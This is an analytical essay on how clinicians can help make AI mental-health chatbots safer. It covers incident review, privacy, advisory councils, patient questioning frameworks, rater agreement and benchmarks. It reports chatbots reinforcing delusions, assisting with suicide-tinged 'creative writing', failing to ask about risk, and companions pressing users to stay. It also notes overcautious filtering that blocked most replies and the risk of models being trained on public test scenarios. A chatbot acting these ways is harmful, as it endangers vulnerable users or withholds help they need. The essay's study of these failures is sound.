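Clinicians are probably more valuable in investigating serious incidents, where slow, careful reading is an advantage. Suppose a user of Osprey, the imaginary companion app, spends his savings during a manic episode. With his permission, a psychiatrist could read several months of his chats and mark when he began sleeping less, when his business idea became grandiose, and which reply first encouraged him to act on it. Engineers could then test whether the current model responds the same way.

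Hindsight makes this harder, because anyone who knows that the man lost his savings is likely to see early warnings throughout his chats. The psychiatrist should therefore read his chats mixed with similar ones from users who came to no harm, without knowing which are which. If the supposed warnings are just as common in the harmless chats, they are a poor basis for an alarm.

Advice on escalation raises similar problems. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those people were dangerous or what happened to them. OpenAI also says it is working with experts in mental health and violence prevention on automated ways to intervene earlier, and it plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which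 someone fixates on violence. A clinician should ask what the person is likely to do next, because ending the chat might interrupt a dangerous line of thought or leave an angry person alone with it.

It is also unclear what a clinician owes to someone who is not a patient. A therapist's duties normally come from the relationship with a patient. In the 1976 *Tarasoff* case, California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. A psychologist who reads a stranger's chat for a company has no such relationship, may not know the person's name, and usually cannot ask a follow-up question. Companies should settle in writing who acts on an urgent case, and how quickly, before review begins. Reviewers without clinical training face the same dilemma, so the uncertainty is not a good reason to exclude clinicians.

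The privacy objection is harder to answer. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT* (Smith, 2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said a lawsuit could force the company to produce users' most sensitive conversations. Someone who confides in a psychologist can usually expect confidentiality, with known exceptions, but that protection does not extend to a chat just because a psychologist at the company reads it.

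Removing names helps protect privacy, but the details in a long, intimate conversation can still identify someone. For research and training, companies should ask permission and use donated or invented conversations where they can. Reading a private chat without permission is easier to justify when someone's life may be at risk, and companies should tell users in advance that this might happen.

### Advice and the power to delay a release

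OpenAI has the best-documented arrangement for getting clinical advice. In August 2025 it said it was working with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries. By October it had a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them had recently contributed to its mental health research. OpenAI says its Council on Well-Being and AI worked with the physician network on the trusted contact feature.

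Mental health experts who advise a company can improve a product but may have no say in whether it is released. One example is "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotic text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI's wellbeing council unanimously objected when the company briefed it on the plan in January 2026. Members warned that AI erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

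OpenAI kept working on adult mode. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that the council has eight members and that the company's age check at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* reports that OpenAI later delayed the feature while continuing to explore it. The council's advice and the faulty age check may each have contributed to the delay, but the council had no power to impose one.

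Experts also advise other companies. Anthropic said in December 2025 that it was working with ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of crisis lines, and with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which was gathering guidance from clinicians, researchers and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. The researchers who ran the Therabot trial had more direct control than these advisers because they supervised every conversation, which a service with hundreds of millions of users cannot do.

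Critics reasonably suspect that companies use experts for their reputation. A company chooses its advisers, may pay them, and decides which of their findings to publish. "We worked with more than 170 mental health experts" sounds reassuring even if those experts opposed some of what the company did next. But refusing all company money would keep clinicians away from the data and the people who can change the product. It would be better for advisers to insist, before they start, that the company disclose what it pays them, let them publish their objections, and answer those objections in public.

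Some clinicians might also want a veto. In medical research, an ethics committee can already refuse to let a study begin. The case against a broad veto is that clinicians may be too cautious about everything outside the harm they know best. The two trainees in Lyu and colleagues' study kept a setting that left barely one in nine replies alone. It seems more sensible to give an independent panel the narrower power to delay a release for a fixed period if the company has not tested a specific serious risk, such as how an erotic companion responds to a suicidal user. The panel would have to give its reasons, and the company would know in advance what evidence would satisfy it.

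### Asking patients about AI

Most clinicians will never advise an AI company, but they can ask their own patients about chatbots. Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026) reports that a paper in *JAMA Psychiatry* recommends this and that the American Psychological Association (APA) supports it. Saba, who co-wrote the paper, also suggests that patients bring their chatbot conversations into therapy. These could show a therapist what a patient worries about between sessions. The patient should choose what to share, because someone who expects the therapist to read everything may stop being honest with the chatbot without becoming more honest with the therapist.

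*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) offers a structure for these conversations. AWARE stands for AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning.

| Domain | A suggested question | What the answer might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | "What types of personal or health information do you share with AI?" | Heavy use, or a privacy risk the patient has not considered |
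| Why | "What needs does AI meet that other resources do not?" | Loneliness, reassurance seeking or a gap in care |
| Attachment | "What is it like when you are unable to use AI?" | Comfort, grief or dependence |
| Reality and risk | Has AI played a role in decisions about treatment or medication? | Unsafe advice, or support for a delusion |
| Effect on functioning | "How, if at all, has using AI changed your sleep?" | Benefit or damage in daily life |

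The later questions matter because a clinician can learn little from hours of use alone. A patient who practises for job interviews with a chatbot and one who asks it whether her tablets are poisoning her might both spend two hours a night on it.

Hudon and colleagues warn against treating AI use as a sign of illness, and they do not want clinicians to ask every patient the full set of questions. Someone who uses ChatGPT to summarise lecture notes needs little further discussion. If a patient says that a chatbot has influenced suicidal thoughts or a strange belief, the clinician should carry out the usual assessment, because AWARE does not measure risk. Hudon and colleagues organised the framework from existing literature, but it is untested and nobody has shown that using it improves care.

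Its advice on medical notes could help immediately. A useful note records how much the patient uses ChatGPT, what for, and what effect it seems to have on sleep, work, relationships, beliefs and treatment, including benefits such as coping better with anxiety. The next doctor learns almost nothing from "uses ChatGPT" alone. More detailed notes would also help research like the record searches at Vanderbilt and in Denmark.

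Epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) summarises the APA's advice that clinicians ask patients about chatbot use and watch for dependence and for distorted thinking that a chatbot has reinforced. The guide advises patients to check what an AI tells them and to limit their use so that it does not crowd out sleep, work or other people. A limit may not suit a housebound widower whose AI companion does not displace any human contact. *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* advises clinicians to start by asking what the patient wants from the tool and whether it adds to professional care or replaces it. This seems a better starting point than a time limit, since a patient may be replacing care because of a months-long waiting list.

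Clinicians who suspect a chatbot has harmed a patient can report the case to the company or a regulator, or publish a case report, if the patient gives permission. They should include the relevant messages, the name of the model and anything else that could explain the harm, such as a new drug or a week without sleep. One report cannot show that the chatbot was responsible, but several similar reports about the same feature would give the company good reason to look for the problem in its own data.

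### Does their involvement reduce harm?

There is very little direct evidence that involving clinicians makes users safer. The best available evidence, from OpenAI, is encouraging. Clinicians helped update GPT-5, and psychiatrists and psychologists in the company's network compared more than 1,800 replies to serious mental health situations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

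However, GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and some of the improvement might have happened without clinicians. The experts who judged the replies also came from the network that had helped OpenAI decide what a good reply was. A model that learns to meet their standard will score well on it whether or not the standard is right. The comparison also covers only replies to hard cases, so it does not show that fewer users became ill or hurt themselves.

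Expert advice also doesn't guarantee that a product will be safe. Bonifacic's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas in Common Sense Media's tests. The experts' advice may still have been good, because OpenAI may not have followed it, or the model may not have behaved as the company intended.

A company could test the value of clinicians fairly cheaply by training two copies of the same model, one on replies written by clinicians and the other on replies by careful writers with no clinical background. Outside experts who did not know which was which could score the results, and users could report how they were doing three months later. If the two copies performed equally well, the company could save its clinicians for incidents and difficult rules.

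A more radical objection is that advice of this kind treats the wrong problem. A contribution to *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the harms come from companies' incentives and from the technology itself, so some systems need outright limits instead of guardrails and best practices. This is persuasive for features that make money by exploiting attachment. A company doesn't need a psychiatrist to stop its companion from begging users to stay, and if it keeps that feature because it is profitable, lack of advice isn't the problem. The argument is less persuasive for general assistants, because people will tell them about suicidal thoughts whatever the business model, and somebody has to decide how they should reply.

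### What users and other disciplines add

People who have lived through a crisis with a chatbot know things that clinicians do not. The Pulitzer Center article describes Jim, who spent weeks after a psychotic episode wondering whether it was a freak event caused by his own troubled history. He then learned that similar things were happening to people around the world with different chatbots. Jim himself raised this pattern with the mental health worker supporting his recovery, who confirmed that his experience fitted a growing number of cases.

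Someone like Jim could also tell designers which warning he would have listened to and which would have driven him to another chatbot. A clinician usually meets people after the crisis and has to guess. But people who have recovered and are willing to talk about it may differ from those who are still ill, and one person's account can be as misleading as one doctor's. Companies should also consult users who are content, because they stand to lose most if a safeguard removes a companion they value. Paying people for this work would help those with little money take part.

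Other disciplines catch mistakes that neither patients nor clinicians are likely to notice. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the rise in blocked replies came mostly from how a language model handled a reworded question, and finding this took technical analysis. The study's list of crisis resources covers only the United States, so using the system elsewhere would require translators, local clinicians and people who know which services answer the phone.

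Lawyers and regulatory specialists can turn clinical concerns into requirements that an outsider can check. Maastricht University's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* describes a proposal by Mindy Nunez Duffourc, Falk Gerrik Verhees and Stephen Gilbert that chatbots should state that they are not approved mental health tools, avoid posing as therapists, and recognise when a user needs professional support. They suggest simple, open tools for continually testing chatbots against these criteria. A patients' group or a journalist could use such tools to check a companion after every update, without needing an invitation from the company.

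## How far clinicians agree when they judge chatbot replies

If clinicians often disagree about chatbot replies, a chatbot's safety score depends partly on which clinicians rated it. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has given his dog to his sister and finally feels at peace, and the chatbot replies that it is glad he feels calmer. One psychiatrist might see a dangerous failure to ask about suicide, while another might consider it a kind reply to an ambiguous message.

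Inter-rater reliability is the consistency between different raters. Published figures for clinicians who judge chatbots range from almost no agreement to good agreement, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the clinicians judged and how the researchers calculated reliability.

### How clinical evaluation works

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an automated test called VERA-MH against human experts. Their study shows the usual steps:

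1. **Write scenarios.** Clinicians wrote ten user profiles that varied in suicide risk and openness. Language models played these users in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.
2. **Define a rubric.** VERA-MH's scoring guide covers whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, stays supportive and respects the limits of an AI. Each gets one of four ratings: best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, or not relevant.
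3. **Rate the conversations.** Three clinicians independently rated each one without knowing which chatbot had taken part.
4. **Measure agreement.** The researchers calculated how much more often the clinicians agreed than they would have by chance.
5. **Check an automated judge.** A language model applied the same rubric, and the researchers compared its ratings with the clinicians' majority view.

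The last step makes large tests practical. Transluce, an AI evaluation group, simulated more than 50,000 conversations for a test it published in August 2026, far more than clinicians could read. But if clinicians' ratings are unreliable, a judge's agreement with them is weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

### Results that seem to conflict

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies by four models to invented messages about problems such as psychosis, self-harm and ADHD. After a 90-minute session practising with the scoring rubric together, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy and potential harm. Agreement looks much higher in *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), where clinicians filled in a detailed checklist on whole conversations.

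Some of these studies report raw agreement, the percentage of times raters gave the same answer. Others report a coefficient such as Krippendorff's alpha or the intraclass correlation (ICC). On these scales, 1 means perfect agreement, and a value near 0 means the ratings agree little more than they would by chance.

| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 360 single replies, on eight broad qualities | ICC 0.087 to 0.295 |
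| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 27 clinicians | Single replies within conversations (488 ratings) | ICC 0.31 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians, 3 per conversation | 90 whole conversations, on suicide risk | Alpha 0.77 |
| OpenAI | Clinicians in its network | Replies, as desirable or undesirable | 71–77% raw |
| Vowels and colleagues | 6 clinicians, at least 3 per conversation | 151 whole conversations, on a detailed checklist | 89% raw |

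### Why 75% agreement can be unimpressive

OpenAI's 77% and VERA-MH's 0.77 mean very different things. Suppose two clinicians judge the same 200 replies and each approves 70% of them.

| | B approves | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 115 | 25 | 140 |
| A rejects | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The two clinicians agree on 150 of the 200 replies, or 75%. But two people who each approved 70% of replies at random would both approve 49% (0.7 × 0.7) and both reject 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree on 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.40.

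Kappa depends heavily on how often the raters approve replies. With the same 75% raw agreement, kappa would be 0.50 if each clinician approved half the replies, but only 0.02 if each approved 85%. OpenAI does not give the approval rates behind the 71–77% agreement it reports. If each clinician approved 70%, kappa would be between about 0.31 and 0.45, which fits the company's description of inter-rater reliability as "fair".

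In the VERA-MH study, pairs of clinicians gave the same rating about 83% of the time, not far above OpenAI's best figure. The clinicians had four ratings to choose from and used them fairly evenly, so chance alone would have produced only about 28% agreement. Correcting for chance therefore turns their modest lead in raw agreement into a large one.

Very high rates of raw agreement can be the least informative, because clinicians who pass nearly every reply will usually agree by chance. In the study by Vowels and colleagues, clinicians agreed 98.2% of the time on items about clinical judgement, but the chatbots in the benchmark averaged 99.8 out of 100 on those items. Two clinicians who each passed 99% of replies at random would agree about 98% of the time.

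The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between the replies. For all eight qualities together, Jafari and colleagues estimated this share at about 27%, with the rest due to differences between raters and to error. An ICC can be low because raters are careless, because one rater is always harsher than another, or because the replies are too similar to tell apart.

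### What the raters had to judge

Someone who rates a single reply has to imagine the person who will read it. One of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists pointed out that psychiatrists might each imagine a different person. A whole conversation gives raters more information about that person. If the man with the dog later mentions that he is moving abroad for work, both psychiatrists will probably worry less.

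Weilnhammer and colleagues' results fit this explanation but cannot confirm it. Their clinicians' agreement was only 0.31 on single replies, while one psychiatrist who scored whole conversations agreed well with the automated judge (0.73). However, that psychiatrist was the study's lead author and had helped to write the simulated users, so he probably knew better than most what the judge was meant to detect.

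The rubric probably matters more. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed most about boundaries, or how clearly the chatbot showed its limits. One gave high marks only if the reply explicitly told the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply was not presented as therapy and suggested professional help. VERA-MH's rubric settles this in advance by classing a failure to mention being an AI as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm. Clinicians who follow the rubric can then agree even if they think the rule is too strict or too lenient.

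A narrow rubric therefore moves some of the disagreement from the people who rate replies to the people who write the rules. This is useful because a company can publish a rule and critics can challenge it. A reliability of 0.77 shows that clinicians can apply VERA-MH consistently, but it is much weaker evidence that other clinicians would have written the same rules. All six raters also worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test, and received feedback during the study, so clinicians from elsewhere might agree less.

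Clinicians still disagree seriously about suicide when they use detailed rubrics. In Vowels and colleagues' study, clinicians chose the same level of suicide risk 65.7% of the time, compared with 83.9% for self-harm. In the VERA-MH study, more than a quarter of the disagreements were between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". This happens partly because one serious fault is enough for the worst rating. If one clinician thinks the chatbot should have given a crisis number and another doesn't, they can give opposite ratings even if they agree about everything else.

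Jafari and colleagues found that the psychiatrists disagreed on every topic, and somewhat more where mistakes could be fatal, but the differences between topics were small. Scores for replies that might support suicidal thoughts lay an average of 0.60 points from the middle of the group, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest for suicide and self-harm, but in their figures it was marginally greater for replies that might reinforce hallucinations.

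### Three psychiatrists with three standards

Interviews after the ratings suggested that each psychiatrist had a consistent outlook:

- **Expert A put safety first.** A reply that avoided direct harm generally passed, even if it did little to help.
- **Expert B cared most about engagement.** A safe reply could still fail if it was so cold that the user closed the chat and never asked for help again.
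- **Expert C looked at cultural context.** Since a chatbot cannot know who its users are or whom they can turn to, Expert C wanted it to state its limits explicitly.

All three experts would probably want the chatbot to ask the man with the dog whether he was safe. But if it asked in one stiff sentence and listed a hotline, Expert A might be satisfied, Expert B might worry that he would leave, and Expert C might ask whether the hotline served his country or offered help in his language.

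Companies often average such ratings before using them to train a model. When Expert A gave a reply a 4 on boundaries, Expert C gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. The average is 3, a score neither psychiatrist gave. Jafari and colleagues argue that this kind of averaging creates a set of values that nobody deliberately chose and that may not match any coherent approach to care.

The effect of averaging the experts' scores depends on how the company uses the average. Suppose Experts A and B give a reply a 4 and Expert C gives it a 2, for an average of 3.3. If the company trains only on replies that average at least 3.5, Expert C's low score excludes a reply that both colleagues liked. If it instead trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies, Expert C has almost no influence, because 92% of Expert C's boundary scores were 2, and giving nearly every reply the same score rarely changes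 which one ranks higher. The training data would then reflect little of Expert C's concern about isolated users.

Averaging scores still makes sense when raters differ by chance. In this study, averaging three raters' scores raised overall reliability from 0.27 to 0.53. By the standard formula, averaging the scores of nine similar psychiatrists would raise it above 0.75, which many researchers consider excellent, but scores for boundaries would need about 32 psychiatrists to reach that level. Even then, the average would only be a stable estimate of what psychiatrists think, and they could be wrong about what helps users.

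The evidence that these disagreements are matters of principle is good for boundaries, where the scores closely match the interviews, but weaker elsewhere. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the study cannot show how consistently they would rate the same reply again. Jafari and colleagues also describe the harm scores inconsistently. In one place 5 is the best score on every quality, and in another a high harm score means more harm. If the first description is right, Expert C judged the replies less harmful than the other two psychiatrists did, which would undermine the picture of Expert C as a uniformly strict rater. The study has only three raters, all trained in the United States, and Jafari and colleagues call for other panels to repeat it.

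### Can a language model replace the clinicians?

Automated judges agree with clinicians about as much as clinicians agree with each other. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o's ratings had a reliability of 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view. Vowels and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, and it matched the clinicians' consensus 94.2% of the time, while pairs of clinicians agreed 89.4% of the time.

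A consensus is easier to match than one person's ratings because it removes many individual errors, so this result does not show that the judge is better than a clinician. Bentley and colleagues made a fairer comparison by treating the judge as one more rater alongside the clinicians. Overall reliability was 0.76, compared with 0.77 for the clinicians alone, so the judge performed much like an additional clinician.

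Weilnhammer and colleagues found that their judge's scores correlated at 0.49 with an individual clinician's, while two clinicians' scores correlated at only 0.41. Exceeding 0.41 is a modest result because individual clinicians' ratings are noisy. If their quirks are unrelated, a judge that perfectly captured everything they have in common would correlate with any one of them at only about 0.64, the square root of 0.41. At 0.49, the judge captures much of their shared view but not all of it.

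A language model used as a judge can also score well overall and still miss the most serious cases. Bentley and colleagues tried four language models as judges in the VERA-MH study, and the models missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings where most clinicians saw a high potential for harm. A company that relied on one of these models alone would release its chatbot without counting some serious failures.

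AI judges are very consistent, which makes them useful for comparing models. GPT-4o gave almost identical ratings when it judged the same conversations five times (0.98). In *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), judges from three companies scored 20 models on 610 health conversations that clinicians had confirmed were relevant to mental health, and they ranked the models almost identically. But the judges could all share a bias, such as favouring long, warm replies, and their agreement would not reveal it.

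A judge that works for one chatbot may also work less well for another. When GPT-4o was the judge, its agreement with the clinicians was 0.92 on its own conversations and 0.71 on Gemini 3's. Favouritism may not explain the gap, because the clinicians also agreed with each other most about GPT-4o, and judges from other companies showed a similar pattern. Bentley and colleagues had noticed in practice sessions that longer replies covering more ground were harder to rate consistently. Researchers should therefore check a judge again whenever chatbots' style changes. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, by Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, offers a way to do this with 10,000 real therapeutic conversations, which seem a better basis than simulated ones alone.

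### What to do when clinicians disagree

The best remedy for a disagreement depends on its cause. If a rater overlooked a crisis number at the end of a long reply, the raters can talk it over and correct the mistake. Researchers call this adjudication. Vowels and colleagues used a version in which two members of the research team reviewed ties and discrepancies against the conversation and the rubric.

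Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication can settle disagreements like the one over boundaries, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible standard and the final label might only show who was more senior or more stubborn. They also warn that long training sessions can teach raters to conform. These are good reasons not to treat a negotiated label as the truth. But the chatbot can send the man with the dog only one reply, so somebody still has to decide what it should be.

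Narrow factual questions, like those in Lyu and colleagues' system, can also help. Clinicians will rarely disagree about whether a reply mentions that it comes from an AI. The company can consult clinicians and users, then decide openly whether every reply should mention this. But some important qualities are hard to break down this way, since a reply can ask about suicide, show warmth and give a hotline number and still sound formulaic.

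Researchers can also keep the dissenting ratings. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their outlook before they start rating, so that a crisis line could give more weight to ratings from experts whose approach suits its work. Developers of a general assistant can't easily do this, because they don't know whether the next user will be in danger or just curious. They could still have the assistant respond more cautiously, or involve a person, in the kinds of case that divide experts. *Moving Beyond Medical Exam Questions* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset along these lines, in which clinicians annotated everyday decisions about diagnosis, treatment and similar matters that often have no single right answer.

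Every study should at least report reliability for each quality separately. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the psychiatrists' reliability was low for both active listening (0.295) and boundaries (0.087), but more than three times as high for the first, a difference that a single overall figure would have hidden.

### MentalHealthBench and how recent models perform

Most mental health tests of chatbots focus on emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open benchmark that also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and helping someone else. OpenAI developed it with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), the experts came from 22 countries, and the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages. The simulated users include teenagers, adults and caregivers.

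It scores replies against 5,262 weighted criteria, or about four per conversation. Suppose the experts gave 10 points for asking the man with the dog about suicide, 5 for warmth and 3 for suggesting that he call his sister. A warm reply that suggested calling the sister but never asked about suicide would earn 8 of the 18 points, or 44%. If the experts had instead given 10 points for warmth and 5 for asking about suicide, the same reply would earn 72%. So raters could agree on which criteria a reply met and still disagree about whether it was good.

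Including ordinary conversations is a real improvement, because a test made up entirely of emergencies cannot reveal an overcautious chatbot.

Recent models do well on tests of obvious danger. Transluce tested 77 model versions from eight developers and found that the newest ones almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. These newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They had more trouble when a risky request looked like an ordinary task, and some would help with creative writing even when details suggested that the story was about the user's own suicide.

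The clearest remaining weakness is that many chatbots don't ask enough questions. Vowels and colleagues tested 33 models in 125 configurations. The average score was 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring risk, where scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score and Claude Fable 5 the best score for handling risk. In half of the conversations in the VERA-MH study, the automated judge rated the chatbot as having failed to check properly whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. Those models were older, but two separate teams using different rubrics found the same kind of failure, so it is unlikely to be due to how one team defined a good reply.

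### Do high scores predict better outcomes for users?

Nobody has shown that a chatbot with a higher score on these benchmarks leaves its users better off. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether VERA-MH's results carry over to real conversations and outcomes.

It is still reasonable to expect some connection between scores and outcomes for users at the bottom of the scale. A chatbot that supplies suicide methods is very likely to be more dangerous than one that refuses, and fixing it shouldn't have to wait for a trial. The connection is much more doubtful near the top. The best configurations in Vowels and colleagues' benchmark were 0.01 points apart overall, a difference no user could plausibly notice.

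Scores can also rise without any benefit to users. VERA-MH and SIM-VAIL, Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated test, are public, so developers could train models on their scenarios, deliberately or by accident. Vowels and colleagues keep their operational prompts secret to prevent this, but that makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the scenarios are fair. All these tests rely mostly on simulated users. Clinicians rated the way VERA-MH's simulated users communicate as only "somewhat realistic", and these users tended to repeat themselves.

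Some consequences of a reply appear too late for any rater to see. A psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study gave the example of telling someone they are doing fine, which may feel supportive at the time but delay treatment for years. That reply would probably gain points for warmth on a benchmark.

A large company could test directly whether people are more likely to seek help after using a model that clinicians score higher. It could randomly assign consenting adults to one of two models that both meet a minimum safety standard but differ in how well they explore risk. A week later, researchers could ask whether each person had contacted a friend or a professional about what was troubling them. If 10% had done so with the lower-scoring model and 12% with the higher-scoring one, about 3,800 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. A study of deaths or suicide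 attempts would need to be far larger because these are much rarer. If the higher-scoring model made no difference to whether people sought help, clinicians would have good reason to revise the rubric, even if their scores had agreed closely.
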